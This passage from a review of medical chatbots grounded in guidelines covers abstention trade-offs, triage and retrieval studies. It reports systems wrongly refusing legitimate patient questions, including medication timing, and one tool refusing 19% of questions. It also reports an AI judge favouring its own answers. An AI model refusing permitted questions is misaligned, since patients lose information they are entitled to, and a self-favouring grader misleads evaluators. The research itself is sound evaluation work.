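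The choice between the two abstaining systems depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer scores 0. The narrow set then scores 29.4 − 0.6c and the guidelines score 61.6 − 8.4c. These scores are equal when c is about 4.1, so the narrow set is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

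The same reasoning applies to a single question. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering is better than abstaining when:

c < p / (1 − p)

The limit on c is 4 for the base model, which is 80% accurate, 7.3 for the guidelines, and 49 for the narrow set. If someone asks whether walking is good for a sore back, a wrong answer will rarely do much harm, so the base model may as well reply. If a parent asks about a child's dose of a dangerous drug, c could easily be more than 49, in which case even a system that is right 98% of the time should refer the parent to a pharmacist.

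Scoring "no answer" as 0 is a simplification, because someone with chest pain who gets no advice may wait when they should call an ambulance. If "no answer" scores −0.5 instead, the base model's limit rises from 4 to 6.5. People who get no answer may also ask another chatbot, which has a similar effect to falling back on the base model, except that the developer never sees the errors. *ASHABot*, the chatbot for Indian health workers, replied "I don't know" to 264 of 1,612 clinical questions. Nurses supplied consensus answers to a few of these, but the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere by the time they arrived.

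The two systems that fall back on the base model nearly tie only if the base model is right about 80% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the narrow set gives 92.4 right answers per 100 questions and the guidelines give 88.6, fewer than the 90 from the base model alone. As base models improve, a small, very accurate set becomes more attractive than a large, moderately accurate corpus. This assumes that the base model is equally good on every question, but it may well be weaker on the unusual ones that a source doesn't cover.

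A developer can also use both sources, checking the narrow set first. If the guidelines cover everything in the set and remain 88% accurate on the other questions they cover, the combined system gives 64.6 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones, and abstains on the rest. That is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the guidelines give alone.

### Sorting questions into answer, defer and refuse

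Since the cost of an error varies so much, some systems sort questions by risk before they answer. Zhang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, describes a prototype for patients with heart failure and their caregivers. It draws on The Heart Hub, a Canadian educational website, and has three kinds of reply:

- **Answer.** For factual questions, such as which tests diagnose heart failure, the system quotes the website.
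- **Defer.** For questions about managing one's own health, such as what lifestyle changes to make, it first recommends asking a professional and then quotes general advice from the website. The study calls this "helpful deferral".
- **Refuse.** If a question is outside the website's scope, or asks for a diagnosis or a specific treatment, the system gives a stock reply that it lacks the information and that the patient should consult a professional.

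GPT-3.5 sorted 109 test questions as follows:

| Correct category | Sorted as answer | Sorted as defer | Sorted as refuse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (66) | 43 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Defer (17) | 2 | 11 | 4 | 65% |
| Refuse (26) | 0 | 0 | 26 | 100% |

The system refused every question it should have refused, and 27 of its 29 errors were too cautious. Most of these did little harm, because a patient whose question moved from "answer" to "defer" would still get the information, with a warning in front. The 12 wrongful refusals are more serious, because they withheld information that patients need and the website had. They make up 14% of the questions the website could help with, and include whether to take ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril, with or without food, and what to do about dizziness while taking them.

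GPT-3.5 also ran a second check, replacing any drafted answer that didn't address the question with the stock refusal. This check was right for 91% of the "answer" questions and 96% of the "refuse" questions, but only 71% of the "defer" questions. "Defer" questions are hard to sort because general and personal advice overlap. For example, "How can I manage my heart failure care effectively?" could reasonably count as either.

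The results probably overstate how well the system works. GPT-3.5 wrote the test questions from the website and proposed their categories, which researchers then reviewed, so the test partly compared the sorter with its own earlier output. The questions were also clear and limited to one topic. Zhang acknowledges that the system has trouble with abbreviations and everyday terms, and no patients have tried it.

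Using one refusal for both irrelevant and dangerous questions is also a problem, because someone who asks about car insurance needs only a polite no, while someone with alarming symptoms needs to know how urgently to seek care. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for pregnant women and new mothers in India that separates the two. Before searching any guideline, the system checks for warning signs and the stage of pregnancy. For example, it treats a severe headache with changes in vision as a crisis during pregnancy, but as a reason to seek care the same day after the birth. It responds to emergencies with a message that experts wrote in advance, has separate messages for questions it should refuse, and answers the rest from guidelines.

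On 150 test questions written from expert-designed cases, the system flagged 78 of 90 emergencies (86.7%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 60 other questions (15%). It flagged 95.6% of the emergencies that needed immediate help and 77.8% of those that needed same-day care.

The team also ran the system on 781 questions from real users. It sent a prepared message for only 17, and three experts checked these. All four emergency messages were appropriate, but 2 of the 13 refusals were wrong. One was for a routine nutrition question, and the other was for a vague description of pain that could have been an emergency. The project's partners would rather refuse some valid questions than answer a risky one badly, but refusing the question about pain was itself risky. The experts rated the safety of only 59 other answers, all free-form, so the system could have missed emergencies in the questions they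 didn't review.

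## Whether vetted text makes answers more accurate

The worked example above assumed that a guideline corpus raises accuracy from 80% to 88% on the questions it covers. Researchers who have measured such effects disagree about whether there is any gain. In one test on neurology questions, limiting a chatbot's web search to professional sites raised its share of correct answers from 60% to 78%. In another test, on general medical questions, giving GPT-4o passages from medical literature and other sources lowered its share of answers without factual errors from 68% to 62%.

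The neurologists compared vetted web pages with the web as a whole, while the other team compared retrieved text with no text. Other researchers have compared commercial products, which differ in many ways besides their sources. Measuring what grounding adds requires testing the same model on the same questions with and without the source.

### Limiting a web search to professional sites

In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested Perplexity, a search service whose language models write answers from the web pages they find. They used 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines, half asking for facts and half describing a patient. Three Perplexity models answered each question four times by searching the whole web and four times by searching only the Academy's website and neurology.org,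 which hosts its journals. Neurologists graded the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which set-up had produced them.

| Perplexity model | Correct, whole web | Correct, two professional sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, which searches its own index of medical literature, got 82.5% right on the same questions.

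Sonar, the weakest model, gained the most from the restriction. Its odds of a better grade were half as high when it cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro showed no significant effect of this kind, so a stronger model may be better at discounting poor pages. It still gained about 8 points from the restriction, but its share of outright wrong answers hardly changed. For the two stronger models, the restriction mostly turned answers with small errors or gaps into correct ones. For Sonar, it also cut the share of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7%.

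The restriction only takes a setting in Perplexity's software. In the team's earlier work, a GPT-4o system with direct access to only the relevant guidelines scored a point or two below the two stronger Perplexity models with the restriction on. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of a guideline corpus without building one.

However, the team wrote the questions from guidelines that the Academy publishes on its website. Limiting the search to that site excluded blogs, but it also directed the software to the source of the answers. A neurologist whose question falls outside those guidelines would not get this help and might do better searching the whole web. The team also didn't test the models with search turned off, so the results don't show whether searching the web made their answers more accurate.

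### When retrieval lowered accuracy

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a study led from Yale, tested models with and without retrieval. It used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors, taken from K-QA, and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question twice, once without retrieved text and once with 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the passages, the citations and the answers.

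Only 22% of the passages supported even part of a statement that a good answer had to include, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Results were a little better for the patients' questions, where 28% of the passages gave some support and 25% of the questions had no supporting passage. All 16 passages together supported only a third of the essential statements, so the models had to supply the rest from memory.

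The models then cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones from those they had. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant. Llama also added references that were not among these passages, and the team could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models. Answers averaged about 20 statements each, and a single false one was enough to fail the whole answer, so a small drop in true statements can cause a larger drop in error-free answers. Retrieval also made the answers slightly less complete. The share of essential statements they covered fell by 5.4 percentage points for Llama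 and 0.4 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's drop of six percentage points amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true, so it is safer to conclude that this kind of retrieval did not help than that it did harm.

Some of the errors clearly came from the retrieved text, though. When one person asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant. Another person asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models correctly described the length of the illness without retrieved text, but when given text about past epidemics, they described the length of the flu season. When someone asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies used that as the standard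 dose.

These examples also show that the store was not much like a guideline corpus. It held about 24 million PubMed articles and 30 million passages from Wikipedia, along with textbooks and other teaching material. The 723,000 passages from guidelines made up little more than 1% of the total. The team searched this store with MedCPT, the embedding model that ranked the right passage first for only 24% of questions in the UK public health study. The results are therefore a good reason to be cautious about searching everything at once, but they don't show that guidelines are unhelpful.

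When the search found support for an essential statement and the model cited it, GPT-4o's coverage of such statements rose from 68.2% to 71.7% and Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. When the search found no support, coverage fell, most sharply for Llama (from 51.3% to 44.8%). The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because a model that cites a passage is more likely to have used it well.

### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

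The Yale-led team tried two remedies. One was a filter, a second model that reads the question and each passage and decides whether to keep the passage. Reranking can put the best passages first but usually still passes a fixed number to the answering model, whereas a filter can reject even a top-ranked passage.

It is hard to filter out irrelevant passages without losing relevant ones. When told simply to pick out the relevant passages, GPT-4o kept only 32% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 3,200 of the experts' judgements, kept 66% of those passages, and 59% of what it kept was relevant, compared with 22% before filtering.

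The other remedy was to rewrite the query. The model first reasons through the question and answers it from memory, and the system then searches with that draft answer instead of the question. When a patient writes only a few words, the draft adds medical terms that a relevant passage is likely to contain, and when the question is a long case history, it leaves out irrelevant details. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of retrieved passages that the trained filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%. However, a wrong draft can lead the search to text that seems to support the mistake.

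The table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of exam questions, with 32 passages retrieved for each question before filtering:

| Exam questions | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | With filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
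| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 12 percentage points on MedMCQA. Plain retrieval accounts for 9.2 of those points, so the two remedies added only 2.8. The remedies made much more difference on MedQA, where plain retrieval lowered accuracy but retrieval with the remedies raised it.

GPT-4o benefited less. The remedies raised its accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, the two sets where it scored lowest. They made no real difference on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93% from memory.

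Sultana and colleagues rewrote exam questions as keywords and reranked the retrieved passages without filtering them, and gained only 1.4 percentage points. They also found that models trained on medical text used retrieved passages better than general-purpose models did. The benefit evidently depends on details of the design, so a developer has to measure it for each system.

All of these gains were measured on multiple-choice exams. The Yale-led team did not have the experts grade the improved system's answers to the patients' questions, so nobody knows whether the remedies would have reversed the fall in factual accuracy.

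### Documents compared with question-answer pairs

A search of preprints found no study that directly compares guidelines with question-answer sets to see which produces better answers to the same questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues come closest, having tested two collections of documents and two of question-answer pairs. One document collection held 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, and the other held extracts from 18 medical textbooks. The question-answer pairs were patient queries with doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic, and 1.2 million questions from Yahoo Answers with answers by members of the public.

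The team tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and five retrieved texts per question. Three of the question sets were multiple choice. The table shows average accuracy on these, with each model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at the end of its name:

| Model | No text | PubMed | Textbooks | HealthCareMagic | Yahoo Answers |
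|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 80.5% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% | 84.0% |

In tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, retrieval usually lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, by 3 to 7 percentage points for Mistral-7B. They summarise its effect as small and inconsistent, typically within 1 to 2 points, which understates these losses.

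The doctors' replies on HealthCareMagic gave the lowest average accuracy, 78.7%, compared with 80.5% for textbooks. This is weak evidence against question-answer sets, because a doctor's reply to a worried patient rarely contains the answer to an exam question. More surprisingly, Yahoo Answers, where anyone could post, did as well as the textbooks, at 80.6%. If the models had relied heavily on the retrieved text, the textbooks should have done much better. The models probably relied mostly on what they had learned in training, and any extra text reduced their accuracy by about the same amount, whatever its source.

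The other seven sets, five of which come from patients and the public, required written answers. The team scored these mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "avoid ibuprofen in late pregnancy", the answer "take ibuprofen in late pregnancy" shares four of its five words and scores 80 out of 100, while "pregnant women should not use NSAIDs after 20 weeks" shares none and scores 0.

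On this measure, every combination of model and store averaged between 12 and 15, and no store improved a model's average by more than 1.2 points. On real patients' questions from the website iCliniq, the doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic beat the next-best store for three of the five models, but by less than a quarter of a point. Answers that differ in safety could easily get similar scores, because the scoring method doesn't distinguish "take" from "avoid". The study therefore can't establish which kind of source is better, especially since neither document store was a guideline corpus and no second reviewer checked the doctors' replies.

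Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested the five models on 100 yes/no/maybe research questions, chosen because an automated judge found that every search method had retrieved enough information to answer them. With passages from BM25, the keyword method, the models' average accuracy rose from 41% to 50%. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 41% to 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%.

The team then mixed 20 unrelated documents in with the useful ones. Average accuracy fell to 29%, worse than with no text and below the 33% expected from random guessing. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 66% to 26%. Twenty irrelevant documents is a lot for a question that needs one or two, but a system that passes on everything its search returns could come close to that.

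### OpenEvidence, UpToDate and the general chatbots

Doctors already use commercial tools that answer from medical literature. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general chatbots did better than these tools. This is the opposite of what should happen if vetted text makes answers more accurate. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, which led to a public dispute.

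The researchers, from the NYU Langone hospital system in New York, first used two public benchmarks, MedQA, which consists of exam questions, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had graded answers to OpenAI's own benchmark, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 was a top performer. The reviewer also pointed out that the questions might have been in the general models' training data and that no physician had checked the results.

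In response, the team tested newer models and replaced the single grader with a panel of three models. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of ChatGPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer:

| System | Average rating | Questions refused |
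|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. But the systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or hallucinations, though 100 questions is a small sample for detecting rare errors. OpenEvidence fell furthest behind on clarity, where it averaged 2.84, and the researchers suggest that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". Refusals may explain much of UpToDate's low average. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, its other answers would average about 3.7, roughly the same as the general models.

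The general models had web search turned on, so they could look things up, as OpenEvidence and UpToDate could. This was therefore not a comparison of grounded with ungrounded answers. The result is evidence that a curated medical index does not guarantee better answers than a strong model gives with ordinary search.

Both companies criticized the study. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence complained that other models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices. In one case, OpenEvidence scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header. The company also noted that the researchers added the clinicians' questions only after the reviewers objected. Kucharski points out that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam the year before, which makes it awkward for the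 company to dismiss exam questions now.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence also alleges a conflict of interest. The company says the researchers asked for access to its software to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. It has asked the journal to retract the paper and wants a public apology. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce the test and that it lacked a rigorous standard for a correct answer. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stand by their results and disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution required.

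The objections to the public benchmarks are sound, but they don't apply to the physicians' ratings. The private questions could not have been in any model's training data. UpToDate's objection about reproducibility is reasonable, since the researchers published their scoring guide and sample questions but not the full set. The questions may also have favoured the general models because clinicians had chosen to put them to ChatGPT. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that rating answers as a whole favours general models, because they write more fluently.

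Later in June 2026, another team collected ratings that favoured OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Physicians in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without names, and said which was better on each of five criteria. The main measure was:

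win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, with the rest tied. That gives a win difference of about 30 percentage points. Against all three rivals together, weighted equally, the win differences for accuracy were:

| System | Win difference for accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
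| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower because its answers were brief. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and it scored about even when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain its lead.

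OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng did the statistical analysis without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have increased the lead but does not explain all of it.

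The ratings may also reflect how the answers came across more than whether they were true. The physicians finished half of the comparisons in about two minutes or less, which is enough time to form an impression of two long answers on five criteria but hardly enough to look anything up. In the main analysis, they saw the answers without citations, yet OpenEvidence's biggest lead was for the quality of its sources, which they could judge only from the text.

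The general models did better on questions clinicians had put to ChatGPT, while OpenEvidence did better on questions physicians had put to it. People may learn what a tool is good at and ask it accordingly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the teams also got opposite results on HealthBench. The general models did better there when the NYU team used a panel of AI models as judges, while OpenEvidence did better when judged by physicians it had recruited, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy.

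The choice of graders probably contributed to that reversal. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude grade the same pairs of answers that the physicians graded. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians and −1 means the reverse, GPT-5.5 averaged −0.20, Claude 0.27 and Gemini 0.47. Pooling the three models' votes did not help (−0.07). The NYU team's panel had the same Gemini model and slightly older versions of GPT and Claude, so their HealthBench result deserves much less weight than their physicians' ratings.

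### Why the results conflict

Retrieval looks best when the researchers write the questions from the text that the system searches. That was the case in the neurology study and the UK public health study. In the UK study, most models with retrieved guidance scored above 95%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' results show the same pattern within a single experiment. One of their test sets, BioASQ, has questions and answers that experts based on PubMed articles. On that set, searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-70B's ROUGE-L score from 21.9 to 29.0. On the other six sets of written answers, searching PubMed either lowered the model's score or raised it by at most half a point.

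Such tests overestimate how much a grounded system would help the public, but the gains are real for any question the source answers. A hospital that answers questions about its own surgical instructions is in much the same position as the neurologists, because it knows its documents contain the answers. A chatbot that takes any health question is closer to the position of the Yale-led team, whose search found nothing for a quarter of the patients' questions.

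The gain from retrieval also depends on how strong the base model is, because retrieval can correct only what the model would otherwise get wrong. Sonar gained more than twice as much as Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, and GPT-4o gained nothing on exams where it already scored about 90%. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes an eye-care system that retrieves guidelines. The system scored 0.55 overall, about the same as GPT-5.2 (0.56) and slightly below GPT-5.4 (0.59). It was about as accurate as both but worse at following instructions.

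Weak models don't always gain more, however. Good passages can help them more, but bad ones also mislead them more easily. In the Yale-led study, 85.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's statements were true when it cited irrelevant passages, compared with 93.8% when it cited relevant ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.2% and 97.1%. A small model, such as one a hospital might run on its own computers, therefore needs text with fewer irrelevant passages.

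Strong models also have gaps in their knowledge, particularly of national guidance. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) uses two benchmarks to test models on Brazil's official clinical guidelines. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the leading commercial models, scored about 80% on both. In one benchmark, half the statements are true, but Gemini called 63% of them true, so it tended to accept false claims about treatment. The researchers trained a model on material generated from the guidelines, and it scored 86.3% on the other benchmark. This isn't grounding, because the model doesn't consult the guidelines when it answers, but the result shows that a strong general model could benefit from official text.

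Keeping bad or unrelated documents out of the store seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model. A search of clinical guidelines could not have returned Poison Ivy the comic-book character, and adding unrelated documents turned a gain into a loss for Llama-3.1-70B. But the neurology study can't show how much of its improvement came from removing bad pages, because the restriction also pointed the search to the pages that contained the answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to keep the clean store and use questions written by people who hadn't looked at it. They would also need to test the model with no text, as Vollmer and colleagues did in their paired experiment on the German oral cancer guideline.

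Nobody ran that test on the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Feng and colleagues tested both only with web search on. The best indication for recent models comes from Bergamaschi and colleagues, whose strongest Gemini model gained 13 points when given a condensed section of the right guidance. But they had written the cases from that same guidance and picked the document themselves, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a patient should expect.

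## The errors that remain after grounding

A chatbot can have the right guideline and still give a patient bad advice. The error may come from the source or from how the model uses it, and a check that catches one kind of error can miss another completely.

### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer can be faithful to its source but false, or true but go beyond the source. Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks what to take for a headache, and the system retrieves the American advice on painkillers:

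| | True | False or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | From the 2025 table: avoid ibuprofen when possible and consider other painkillers | From the 2018 digest: tramadol is an alternative to ibuprofen |
| **Not faithful** | Adds that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people on lisinopril, which isn't in the table | Claims that the table allows ibuprofen if the patient takes it with food |

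A faithfulness check would pass the tramadol answer and fail the kidney warning, although the kidney warning is more use to the patient.

Models seldom detect when a source is wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment throughout reports of clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison, then asked nine models what the trials had found. The models mostly accepted the altered reports, even when the "treatment" was mustard gas or a bowling ball, and one suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

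Telling the models to be sceptical made little difference. Swapping a real treatment for a false one still raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. Neither larger models nor one trained on medical text did better. The questions were about the supplied trials, so following the text was a reasonable interpretation of the task, but a developer still can't rely on the model to detect a bad document.

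### Five kinds of error

Suppose the passage reads: "Adults taking lisinopril should avoid regular ibuprofen. Paracetamol is generally safer. Water tablets increase the risk to the kidneys." An answer based on it could go wrong in five ways:

| Error | Example | Caught by checking against the passage? | Caught by checking whether each statement is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "Ibuprofen is safe two hours after your lisinopril." | Yes | Yes |
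| Contradiction of the passage | "You can take ibuprofen every day." | Yes | Yes |
| True but unsupported addition | "Naproxen carries a similar risk." | Yes | No |
| Omission of a warning | Leaves out the water tablets | No | No |
| Correct passage, wrong patient | Recommends paracetamol to someone with severe liver disease, for whom the usual dose may be too high | No | Rarely |

Omissions and misapplied passages are the hardest errors to detect, because every sentence in the answer may be true and appear in the passage. To find an omission, someone has to decide what the answer should contain, as the doctors did for K-QA.

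An answer can contradict its source only slightly. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) found that when models were told to keep to the supplied text, their main remaining error was overstating it. For example, in an answer about an English test, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". None of the questions was medical, but the same error in a health answer would turn "generally safer" into "safe".

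Omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* sorted 11,909 errors and found that 39.7% were omissions of key points and 16.1% were hallucinations. It tested medical models in general, but most of the unsafe answers from the NICE system were also incomplete, even though the system's faithfulness scores were above 99%.

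### The same models with and without a guideline

In autumn 2025, Vollmer and colleagues compared six systems, only one of which had the German oral cancer guideline. That system was the most accurate, but the systems also differed in other ways. So in July 2026 the team ran a paired experiment in which five models each answered the same 50 questions twice, once from memory and once with five passages from the guideline.

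Experts wrote the questions and took the reference answers from the guideline. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the reference answer without being told which model wrote it or whether that model had the guideline. The judge rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if any claim contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or included made-up specifics.

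| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucinations from memory | Hallucinations with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Overall, hallucinations fell from 106 of 250 answers (42%) to 10 of 250 (4%). Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points, mostly because the three weaker models improved. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance. Both already scored above 4 without grounding, so they had less room to improve.

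Strong models can gain more from grounding when the questions are harder for them. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek scored only 3.68 without grounding and gained 1.24 points with it, as much as Mistral. GPT-5 gained 0.64. Across all five models, accuracy rose by 1.11 points and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%.

When the team gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline instead of relying on the search, its average accuracy score on the 50 questions rose from 4.44 to 4.96, a total gain of 26 points. The search had missed the right passage for four of the questions (8%). Even if DeepSeek had scored 1 instead of 5 on all four, this would explain only 16 of the 26 points. It must therefore have lost some points on questions where it had the right passage, perhaps because the other passages distracted it.

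DeepSeek did not hallucinate in any of the 50 answers it based on the correct section. But it had hallucinated only once with the ordinary search, so this result is weak evidence that a better search would prevent hallucinations. Even with no hallucinations in 50 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

A small pilot on a second guideline gave similar results. On 20 questions about jawbone damage linked to drugs that slow bone loss, accuracy rose by 1.07 points and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%. Both guidelines come from the same specialty, and each contained the answers to the questions used to test it. We should expect more errors when patients ask about something the guideline doesn't cover.

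### Why the experts could tell which answers were grounded

Three surgeons also scored the answers, and their ratings showed nearly the same gain in accuracy, 0.61 points. Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations and shuffled the answers to hide which ones came from models with the guideline. But when asked to guess, the surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 cases, so they knew which answers they might expect to be better.

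Length was probably one clue to which answers were grounded. Grounded answers averaged 264 words, compared with 484 for answers from memory, and were longer in only 4% of pairs. The researchers suspect that the grounded answers were also recognisably more complete and closer to the guideline. Expectations may have affected the scores considerably. When the surgeons rescored the guideline system from the autumn comparison, its average accuracy score rose from 3.80 to 4.78.

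The automated judge doesn't fully solve this problem, because its close agreement with the surgeons' scores could mean it shared their bias. The team therefore puts most weight on figures calculated from the search records. The right passage was among the first five search results for 92% of questions. Depending on the model, 51% to 89% of grounded answers had citations traceable to the supplied text. These figures don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they show only that the search worked and that a reader could trace the advice, not that the advice was right.

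It still seems safe to conclude that the guideline greatly reduced hallucinations on these questions. Bias could explain the whole drop only if the judge was wrong about nearly a hundred answers, each of which it compared with a reference answer. The drop also remained after the team adjusted for length. The size of the accuracy gain is less certain, because general impressions can more easily affect a score from 1 to 5.

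The 42% may overstate how many answers from memory were false. The reference answers came from the 2021 guideline, so the judge could have marked a model down for correctly mentioning a newer treatment, such as pembrolizumab before surgery.

### A chatbot for breast cancer patients

Real patients' questions are harder to answer from guidelines. Boie, Glastetter and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*, gave GPT-4 access to 13 German documents with 3,110 pages in total, mostly guidelines and other material from medical societies. A patient organisation supplied 104 medical questions. A breast cancer specialist judged 91 of the answers correct but only 72 complete. Of the rest, 20 lacked important information. Six answers were potentially harmful:

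| Subject | What was wrong | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression testing | Repeated an outdated statement about reimbursement | Faithful to an outdated source |
| Abemaciclib, a cancer drug | Said nothing about its use before menopause | Omission |
| Abemaciclib | Did not mention the lack of data on starting it two to three years into hormone treatment | Omission |
| Aftercare (two answers) | Gave individual advice on how long check-ups should continue | Passage applied to the wrong patient |
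| Hot flushes | Suggested hormone replacement therapy, which these patients should not take, and no non-drug treatments | Passage applied to the wrong patient |

None of these is clearly an invented fact. The advice on hot flushes may have come from a general menopause guideline in the store, and it would be reasonable for many other women. The developers had also told the chatbot not to mention severe complications unless the patient clearly raised them, presumably to avoid frightening people. Such an instruction could lead a model to leave out a warning.

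For 24 questions, the chatbot reported finding nothing relevant and answered from memory. These included 7 of the 15 questions about diet and supplements, but the specialist judged all 15 answers correct. Eight times, the search missed information that was in the documents, probably because it was in tables, figures or graded lists.

Only one specialist judged the answers for correctness and harm, and the team asked each question once, in April 2024 or earlier. The team didn't test GPT-4 without the documents, so we can't tell whether grounding made harmful answers more or less common.

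### Why the errors persist

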